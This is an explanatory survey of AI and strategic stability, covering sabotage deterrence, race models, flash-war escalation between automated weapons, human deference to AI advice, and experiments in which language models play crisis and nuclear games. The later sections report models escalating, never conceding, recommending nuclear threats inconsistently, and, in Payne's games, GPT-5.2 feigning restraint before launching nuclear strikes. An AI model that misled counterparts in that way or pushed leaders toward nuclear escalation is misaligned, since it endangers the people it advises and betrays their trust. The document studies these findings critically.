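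The threat of sabotage may not deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. A simple calculation supports this. If a state must spend a tenth of what superintelligence is worth to it, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. Mazarr also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to stop it.

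Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if it did not stop the race. A state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow the project, and might choose less alarming methods. They also say that MAIM works by disabling the project and does not rely on retaliation, which makes it deterrence by denial. This is a fair answer to critics who expect it to work exactly like nuclear deterrence. But the saboteur still has to worry that the victim will retaliate, and that fear could make the threat hard to believe.

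Delaney puts rough numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expected this, would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when the argument for it is plausible. Delaney also says China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, so the second figure depends partly on the third.

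### AGI Rideout

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller have since proposed preparing for the shock instead of threatening to prevent it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down, and it draws on the Cold War measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

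Mazarr, who proposes a similar strategy, argues that MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War. In his view, peace held because neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes official policy. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each to disperse and protect its own.

The two approaches conflict most directly over whether to protect data centres. MAIM requires them to remain exposed to attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as evidence of hostile intentions. AGI Rideout treats exposure as the problem, because a vulnerable project invites attack.

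Good defences against a rival's new weapons reduce the loss a state expects if it waits (*d* in the condition for preventive war), so the state has less reason to attack even if it cannot stop its rival's project. Protecting data centres should also discourage an attack on them by making it less likely to succeed. But dispersing an industry takes years, and a rival can watch it happen. If China expected American data centres to be out of reach by 2030, it might attack them in 2029. Defences against new weapons therefore seem the safer part of the strategy to begin with, since they do not take away a rival's chance to attack.

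### What the formal models assume

Several researchers have modelled the race to AGI mathematically. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two identical countries simultaneously choose between a careful approach and a rushed one, and exactly one of them develops AGI.

In a simplified version, the first country to build AGI gains 10 and the other gains 2. If both rush or neither does, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that rushes alone is certain to be first. Rushed AGI also does damage worth *C* to both countries, through accidents or misuse.

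| Damage from rushed AGI | Both careful | One rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 3 | 6 each | 7 for the one that rushes, −1 for the other | 3 each |
| *C* = 5 | 6 each | 5 for the one that rushes, −3 for the other | 1 each |

When *C* is 3, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were careful. When *C* is 5, a country will be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but will still rush if it expects its rival to rush. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and think the race to superintelligence is one. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when *C* passes 4, which is half the difference between first and second prize. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how leaders weigh the prize against the danger.

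Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes more bleakly that fear of catastrophe will not slow a race once it has begun. In the table, a country whose rival is already rushing can expect 6 − *C* if it rushes too and 2 − *C* if it is careful, so it gains 4 by rushing however large *C* is. In Tan's more elaborate model, a larger catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which countries deploy AGI despite expecting a loss.

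This result depends on a catastrophe being equally likely and equally bad whoever deploys AGI. If two rushed projects were more dangerous than one, a country could reduce the risk by being careful. Suppose the damage is 3 when one country rushes but 8 when both do. A country facing a rushing rival would then get −2 by rushing too and −1 by being careful, so it would be careful. Tan also suggests sharing the prize. If the first country gained 7 and the second 5, damage of only 3 would be enough to keep two careful countries from rushing.

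Abraham and colleagues study the decision to speed up, and "preemption" in Tan's title means deploying AGI first, so neither model covers attacking a rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does model sabotage. In the model, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but in the basic game each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

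The prediction therefore depends on sabotage being worthwhile for the country that carries it out. Suppose sabotage would bring a country a gain of 3 units, but also a 20 per cent chance of retaliation that would inflict a loss of 20. The country would then expect a net loss of 1 and would not want to go ahead. Repetition also has an unusual effect in Root's model, because the threat of later punishment often helps rivals cooperate. That threat would not help much if a breakthrough left one side too strong to punish.

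All these models treat each country as a single decision-maker, although private companies do much of the work in the United States. The assumption of a large gap between first and second prize probably matters more. Tan assumes that the country in second place gets almost nothing, but it might do nearly as well as the winner if it could catch up within a few months. With prizes of 10 and 9, any shared damage above 0.5 would be enough for two careful countries to stay careful, and neither would have much reason to bomb the other's data centres.

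## Escalation between automated systems

In a "flash war", automated weapons on two sides would react to each other and turn a minor incident into a battle before either government had understood what was happening or chosen to fight. Nobody has yet fought such a war, so the evidence comes from accidents, wargames and a comparison with a stock market crash.

### How a flash war would unfold

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. Incoming missiles leave too little time for a person to approve each shot, so once a crew turns on the automatic mode, the system can detect and shoot down threats by itself.

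Imagine that Norland and Sudland have both let their systems around the mountain pass return fire without approval. A flash war might go like this:

1. Jamming throws a Norland surveillance drone off course, and it drifts towards a Sudland air defence battery. The battery's software classifies it as an attack drone.
2. Eight seconds later, the battery shoots it down.
3. Norland's software traces the missile to its launcher. Its rules allow it to hit any launcher that has just fired, so it sends a loitering munition that is already overhead. Four Sudland soldiers die.
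4. Sudland's network treats the loss of the battery as the start of an attack and lowers the threshold for firing along the whole border. Other batteries shoot down three more drones, and rockets hit a Norland control post.
5. Norland's software answers each of these strikes.
6. Five minutes after the first shot, an officer reaches Norland's defence minister, who learns that Sudland has killed thirty people and is still firing. Sudland's minister is hearing much the same about Norland.

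Only the classification of the drone was a mistake. From then on, every machine followed its owner's rules.

This sequence depends on four conditions: both governments have delegated the authority to fire, their systems are coupled (one side's shots trigger the other's), the replies come faster than people can follow, and nobody has an effective way to stop them. Most of today's automated defences are only loosely coupled. A system that destroys incoming missiles does the enemy little new harm, so the enemy has little reason to reply. The danger is much greater if software can also fire at launchers, ships or aircraft.

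Whether the fighting grows depends on how many replies each shot provokes. Let *a* be the average number of Norland shots that each Sudland shot provokes, and *b* the average number of Sudland shots that each Norland shot provokes. The exchange tends to grow if *a* × *b* is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. If both are 1.5 and each round of replies takes thirty seconds, one Sudland shot leads to about 171 shots in five minutes, including the first. If only Norland reduces its average to 0.5, the product falls to 0.75 and the exchange ends after an average of six shots. Real forces would also run short of ammunition and targets, but the calculation suggests that one cautious side can sometimes prevent a flash war.

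States may find it hard to remain cautious, because a force could lose its launchers while waiting for an officer's approval. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

### The comparison with the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 9 per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in less than an hour. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account from 2026, attributes this "flash crash" to trading programs that reacted to one another without human intervention. American regulators described a loop that began with a human decision. A fund company had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of share futures at a pace that depended on recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed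 traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

The selling eased after the Chicago exchange that listed the futures automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices recovered. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

A stock exchange can halt all its traders at once, so that none of them gains by trading through the pause, and it can cancel trades afterwards. War has no equivalent of either remedy. Nobody can halt both armies at once, and if Norland's machines stop while Sudland's continue, Norland may lose more of its forces. Nobody can reverse the deaths either. Very low share prices attract buyers, who push prices back up, but casualties give people a reason to keep fighting after the machines have stopped.

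In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Missiles need time to fly, crews have to reload launchers, and armies do not connect their weapons to an enemy's network as traders connect to an exchange. The comparison fits cyber operations better, because software can attack and respond almost instantly.

The crash also shows how an outsider could make such a loop worse. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and American authorities said he had contributed to the crash. In a military crisis, a third country or an armed group might feed false signals to both sides' sensors. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) uses the Cold War term "catalytic" for a nuclear war that a third party sets off.

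### The *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns

The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a descending fighter. The crew were already fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an attack from the air. The accident is therefore better evidence that frightened people misread good data than that automation fails, although it is often cited as an error by an automated system, and The Forge blames Aegis for misidentifying the aircraft.

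The US downing of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is also weak evidence of escalation. Iranian leaders believed that the attack was deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. But about two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

Automation played a larger part in the Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies targets and recommends or carries out attacks. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the software classified it as an anti-radar missile. The operators had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that operators had learned to trust the software.

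Between these two accidents, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that hit the radar. Nobody was hurt. This incident was closer to a flash war than the better-known accidents were, because an automated action provoked an attack. But a person carried out that attack, the battery did not fire back, and the aircraft and the battery belonged to the same coalition.

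These accidents show how an exchange between two opposing automated forces could begin. They do not show how the forces would respond to each other or how fast the exchange would spread, because the Iranian airliner and the two coalition jets could not set off an automated counterattack.

### What wargames have found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an early attempt to study the problem with a wargame. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems during a conflict and used those settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

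The study was exploratory, and a single game cannot establish how often this would happen. No second group played the same crisis without autonomous systems, so the study cannot show how much of the escalation came from their speed. The result does show that experienced people can find the idea plausible. The study also identified an incentive for governments to turn on an automatic mode to look determined, even though they may give up some control by doing so.

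In a more recent game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, participants played Chinese military leaders during a crisis over Taiwan. They had to decide whether to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system had been right 95 per cent of the time in tests. At that rate, a system that classified 200 ships and aircraft a day would get about ten wrong.

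*How AI could make wars go nuclear* gives a first-hand account of a game in which one team turned on an automated weapons system but required a person to give the final order to fire. The system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship without that order, killing several people and bringing the two countries close to war. The malfunction was scripted, so the game is not evidence of how likely one is. But every group kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, which suggests that governments may be slower to delegate authority to machines than theories of flash war assume. The players did not risk losing a real ship by waiting, however, so governments in a real crisis might delegate more readily than they did.

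CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled experiment from 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a country that had to defend an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which learned how advanced the rival's AI was. The rival's moves followed a script that escalated from a crisis to limited strikes and then to attacks across the region.

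The groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they handled the initial crisis or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. They differed most clearly in the last round, when players who did not know about the rival's AI chose stronger conventional attacks, hoping that a show of strength would end the fighting.

CSIS overstates its results when it argues that they count against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about the rival's AI, not the effect of AI itself. It also had so few players that it could have missed a moderate effect, and CSIS calls for more observations. People chose every response from a menu, so a flash war could not have started. The experiment's more useful result is that secrecy about military AI may encourage harsher attacks once fighting has begun.

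### Why machines may signal poorly

In a crisis, governments try to look determined without looking as if they are about to attack, and they often give their forces deliberately loose instructions. Scharre's example is an order to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. A ship's captain can make sense of this order without knowing exactly what it means in practice, but an engineer who builds it into a simpler automated system has to turn it into distances, speeds and time limits. If a rival state's patrol boat lowers its gun as it approaches, the captain may recognise a peaceful gesture, but software that measures only speed and distance would miss it.

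The RAND study concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Restraint is hard to recognise because it often means doing nothing. A battery that holds its fire may be under orders to calm the crisis, or it may be jammed or out of missiles.

Automated systems can also send the wrong signal while working as intended. In an example Stephen Herzog, a professor at the Middlebury Institute, gave for *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the United States tries to destroy a Chinese target with a conventional missile launched from far away. The launch fails, so AI assigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. Using the submarine is a sensible way to hit the target, but firing from so close could cut the time China has to judge whether the attack is nuclear from minutes to seconds.

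Greater autonomy is hard to use as a signal of resolve because a rival cannot see a software setting. Players in RAND's game could treat greater autonomy as a sign of commitment, but Norland would have to announce that it had changed its settings, and Sudland might not believe it. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment.

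Some of CSIS's players were more optimistic and expected a rival's software to classify extra surveillance flights as routine, because wars are rare and most such flights in its data would not have led to one. As with Schelling's radar operators, though, fewer false alarms could mean more missed attacks. Modern AI should also recognise more gestures than older systems do, but it has little time to reason if it must fire within eight seconds.

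### When the only loss is a machine

Losing a machine can provoke less retaliation than losing a crew. Lin-Greenberg found this in wargames where national security professionals responded to the shootdown of an American aircraft. He randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew and kept the rest of the scenario the same. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result. Lin-Greenberg had expected it because losing a drone gives leaders less need to weaken the enemy's forces and makes them less angry.

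He also compares two incidents from 2015. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's shooting down of a Russian drone in October, but after Turkey shot down a Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. A government can disown a drone more easily than a crewed jet because no pilot has been killed or captured.

The best-known case is probably from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to the fact that the aircraft was uncrewed. It had cost about $130 million, but Trump stressed that nobody was aboard, which he said made "a big, big difference". He called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American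 plane nearby but chose not to.

The commander's account, if true, also supports the opposite argument. The Forge argues that Iran probably attacked the Global Hawk because it had no crew. It makes a similar point about a Russian fighter that collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in 2023 while trying to dump fuel on the drone's sensors. Whether milder but more frequent incidents are safer overall depends on how mild and how frequent they are. If ten encounters between crewed aircraft each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious crisis, they cause one crisis on average. Forty drone encounters with a 2 per cent chance each would cause 0.8, but sixty would cause 1.2.

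An incident that starts with a drone can still escalate. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down before it did any damage and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down a crewed Israeli F-16. Israel responded with wider strikes on Syrian air defences and on military positions near Damascus, until Russia helped to calm the situation.

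The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is harder to interpret, because both sides used weapons with some AI but there is no public evidence that the weapons drove the escalation by themselves. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said that Pakistan had sent between 300 and 400 in one night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made loitering munitions. The drones may have let each government hit back without risking pilots, but the conflict still escalated. On 10 May the two countries attacked each other's air bases, and a ceasefire followed that day. Over the four days of fighting, people had time to decide on the main attacks.

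Lin-Greenberg's findings depend on people having time to reflect. Trump could consider that nobody had died, but an automated system would retaliate less for a lost drone only if its designers had programmed it to. In the clash at the pass, Norland's software responded to the loss of a drone by killing four soldiers, so Sudland then had deaths to avenge.

### What could interrupt the exchange

Armed forces could limit the authority they delegate to automated systems. Norland could let its systems destroy incoming missiles automatically but require an officer's approval before they fire at a launcher or ship. It could also allow each unit to respond automatically once before returning to human control, though this pause would not bind Sudland. Norland would lose more under these limits if Sudland really had launched a large attack, so they are easier to accept for a force that can withstand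 a first strike.

Exclusion zones would reduce the number of ambiguous encounters. If each side kept its drones and batteries ten kilometres from the border, a stray drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would take ten minutes to reach the other side's forces, which leaves time for a phone call. But a zone that one country declares alone and enforces automatically could itself cause a clash.

Hotlines are too slow to stop a five-minute exchange, but they can help leaders avoid turning it into a longer war. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In May 2025 the Indian and Pakistani heads of military operations agreed on a ceasefire by telephone, while the United States and other countries pressed them to stop. A call helps only if both leaders can still send orders to their own weapons. Some of CSIS's players worried that attacking a rival's communications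 would leave its AI working with outdated information. Such an attack could also block an order to cease fire.

Agreements about incidents could prevent some clashes from starting. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep their ships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Existing rules fit uncrewed vessels badly, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Some require a lookout on duty at all times, and others cover only vessels and aircraft with crews. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, organised a wargame about a crisis in the South China Sea in which both the United States and China had large uncrewed fleets. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused. Shugart argues that they would give up little by doing so, since the United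 States would probably program its vessels to behave that way anyway. The calculation about replies also supports adopting rules without China, because reducing either side's figure slows the exchange.

Testing can uncover errors such as the misclassified drone, but it cannot fully predict how two opposing systems will interact, because neither side will share its software with the other. An armed force can still run its systems against many simulated opponents, including some that overreact, and measure how many responses each shot provokes.

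International rules on autonomous weapons are still a long way off. On 21 November 2026 governments at UN talks agreed to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement doesn't settle whether they will be, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty to American and Russian opposition. Even binding rules might do little to prevent a flash war if they exempted defensive systems, because a flash war could begin with one of those systems.

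The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. In September it announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to advance autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly, and the published wording does not mention controlling escalation. More drones would mean more encounters with rival forces. But the command could also set common limits on automatic fire and common tests for every service, if the Pentagon gave it that job.

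## AI advice to leaders deciding on force

Software can influence whether a war starts by shaping what leaders know when they decide, even if it has no authority to fire. Erskine and Miller report that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with American special forces have tested systems designed to predict an enemy's attacks. Scale AI offers Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model, for tasks that include planning military operations. There is no public record yet of a leader going to war because of such advice, so the evidence comes from experiments on how people treat a computer's recommendations and on what language models recommend.

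### How advice can change a decision

Suppose software drafts a one-page brief for Norland's cabinet every morning. The ministers keep all their powers, but the brief can affect their decision in four ways:

- It selects threats. Norland collects 400 reports a day about Sudland, and the page has room for five. If the software ranks troop movements above diplomatic messages, the ministers may never learn that Sudland has offered to talk.
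- It lists options. If the page offers an air strike, a ground assault and a blockade, even a minister who picks the mildest has chosen an act of war.
- It states a degree of confidence. In the earlier example, Norland gained from attacking only if its chance of a quick victory was above 75 per cent. A forecast of "80 per cent" favours an attack and "between 50 and 90 per cent" probably doesn't, although the same data could support both.
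- It sets a pace. Ministers who read that the chance to strike will pass in six hours are less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Human advisers do all of this too, but software can do it on a larger scale. If every ministry uses the same model, one mistake can reach the cabinet from several sources that seem independent.

The effect on the number of wars depends on what the software recommends and on how far leaders defer to it. Let *r* be the share of crises in which leaders would attack on their own judgement, *m* the share in which the software recommends attacking, and *d* the share of decisions in which leaders follow the software whatever they think themselves. If the software's advice is unrelated to the leaders' own view, they attack in this share of crises:

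(1 − *d*)*r* + *dm*

Suppose leaders using their own judgement would attack in 10 per cent of crises, and the software recommends attacking in 20 per cent. If leaders defer to the software in a tenth of their decisions, they attack in 11 per cent of crises. If they defer in half, they attack in 15 per cent. But if the software recommends attacking in only 5 per cent of crises, deferring half the time cuts the rate to 7.5 per cent. Researchers have studied deference in experiments with soldiers, and recommendations in experiments with language models, but have rarely studied the two together.

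### Erskine and Miller's four complications

Erskine and Miller organise the risks around four "complications" that AI would bring to decisions on war:

- Machines would displace human judgement. Deterrence assumes that the other side hesitates, feels fear and understands signals as people do. In a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, underwater drones help to start a war partly because one of them cannot interpret a warning shot.
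- People would change how they think. Leaders who rely on a system may accept its output too readily and lose the skill to judge without it.
- Governments might be unable to explain their decisions. Britain could hold an inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and such inquiries depend on records of who argued what. An opaque model may leave no equivalent record of its reasons.
- Institutions would change. Erskine and a co-author, Davis, argue that a state which builds AI into its deliberations could become worse at learning and less responsive to foreign criticism.

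They also doubt that keeping a "human in the loop" solves these problems. A president may not understand how the system reached its conclusion, and there may be more than one system. American intelligence consists of 18 organisations that often see each other as rivals. If each has its own AI, a president could receive contradictory recommendations during a nuclear crisis.

These arguments are about what could happen, and Erskine and Miller accept that their forecast is speculative. The worry about records also has a counterargument, because a government can save every question officials ask a model and every answer they get. Historians usually have less than that from a conversation between a president and an old friend. Erskine and Miller's warning that fluent text can pass for careful judgement is harder to dismiss, though researchers can test whether leaders would defer to such text.

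### Do people trust the software too much?

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a computer's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. The crew of the *Vincennes* made this mistake when they disregarded their computer's correct data.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both errors in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public. The members of the public came from nine countries, had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they could then change their answer after receiving advice, some of it wrong, that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst.

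In the study by Kahn and colleagues, the public changed their answer after 23 per cent of the AI's recommendations and the cadets after 14 per cent. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the AI was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of the trials analysed. The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason.

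Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who are usually right have less reason to change their minds. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public, and AI had become much more familiar by then. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

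Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public and found that automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI. Many ministers probably have a similar level of knowledge.

Soldiers can also trust AI too little. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers rebuilt a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's advice reduced this aversion. One reader of the blog wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching, and quoted the paper's reference to reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system approved some targets in as little as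 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reporting on Lavender was probably wrong.

If people become more sceptical as the stakes rise, leaders deciding on war might be very sceptical of AI advice. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A cabinet might therefore defer most to software that had been right for years, even in a crisis unlike any the software had handled. A minister also cannot check a forecast of Sudland's resolve the way a cadet can check the shape of a wing.

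The closest evidence on strategic decisions comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers' trust in AI for such decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This suggests they would not trust any system automatically, but they may act differently in a crisis than their survey answers indicate.

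### The first crisis games with language models

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment on what models recommend. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. One language model played all eight countries in a simulated world. Each day for 14 days, each country chose from 27 kinds of action. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber attack.

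All five models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training on human feedback, was the most aggressive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same crisis scenario between the United States and China, a comparison that most later experiments lack. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that the models also failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. Both experiments are now dated because their models are several generations old.

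### Can simple instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They changed its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, or added short instructions to its prompt. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

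| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries took about six nuclear actions in ten games without any changes, and none with the instruction to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

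The results are encouraging but do not support a claim that strong. They come from one small model, with only ten games for each change. They show that a model instructed to think about de-escalation will de-escalate, so an official who wanted a more aggressive adviser could probably get one just as easily. A lower temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is restrained.

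A lower score also does not always mean better advice. If Sudland's army is massing at the pass, a model that never recommends reinforcing the pass will get a low score, but its advice may invite an attack. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, published a study of a much more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced their own. They then chose their actions simultaneously, and could depart from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

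Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 of about 650 choices. Nuclear threats rarely worked, as opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It was usually cautious in its four open-ended games against other models, and lost them all. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. In one, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes, which it called "strictly limited to military targets". A simulated accident turned them into all-out nuclear war. There were two other all-out attacks in the tournament.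 One was also caused by an accident, and Gemini chose the other deliberately.

The rules explain some of this. Whichever side chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding usually meant losing territory. The scenario descriptions also included warnings against backing down, such as one that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The scenario with that warning had a deadline, as did another in which defeat meant the end of the regime. The open-ended games had less extreme stakes. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

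The menu also left out reciprocal deals, which often end crises. In 1962, for example, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement over Cuba. Payne's models could make a concession, but they could not make it conditional on the other side making one too. Still, it is striking that they never tried even a symbolic concession. People playing by the same rules might have tried one, but Payne had no human players to compare them with.

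### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in August 2026. Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on nuclear escalation and 25 each on arms control, on stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and on whether to acquire them. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country that the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

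In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. These results look much less alarming than those from Payne's games, but the models answered only a single question, so escalation could not build over several rounds.

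The models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others:

| Model | All five answers agree | Answers mix nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
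| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one of every five runs. An official who asks once will probably not see that recommendation or know that it was possible. If three agencies each ask the same model once, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of them will see it. The president could then hear that the agencies' AI systems disagree, even though they all use the same one. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

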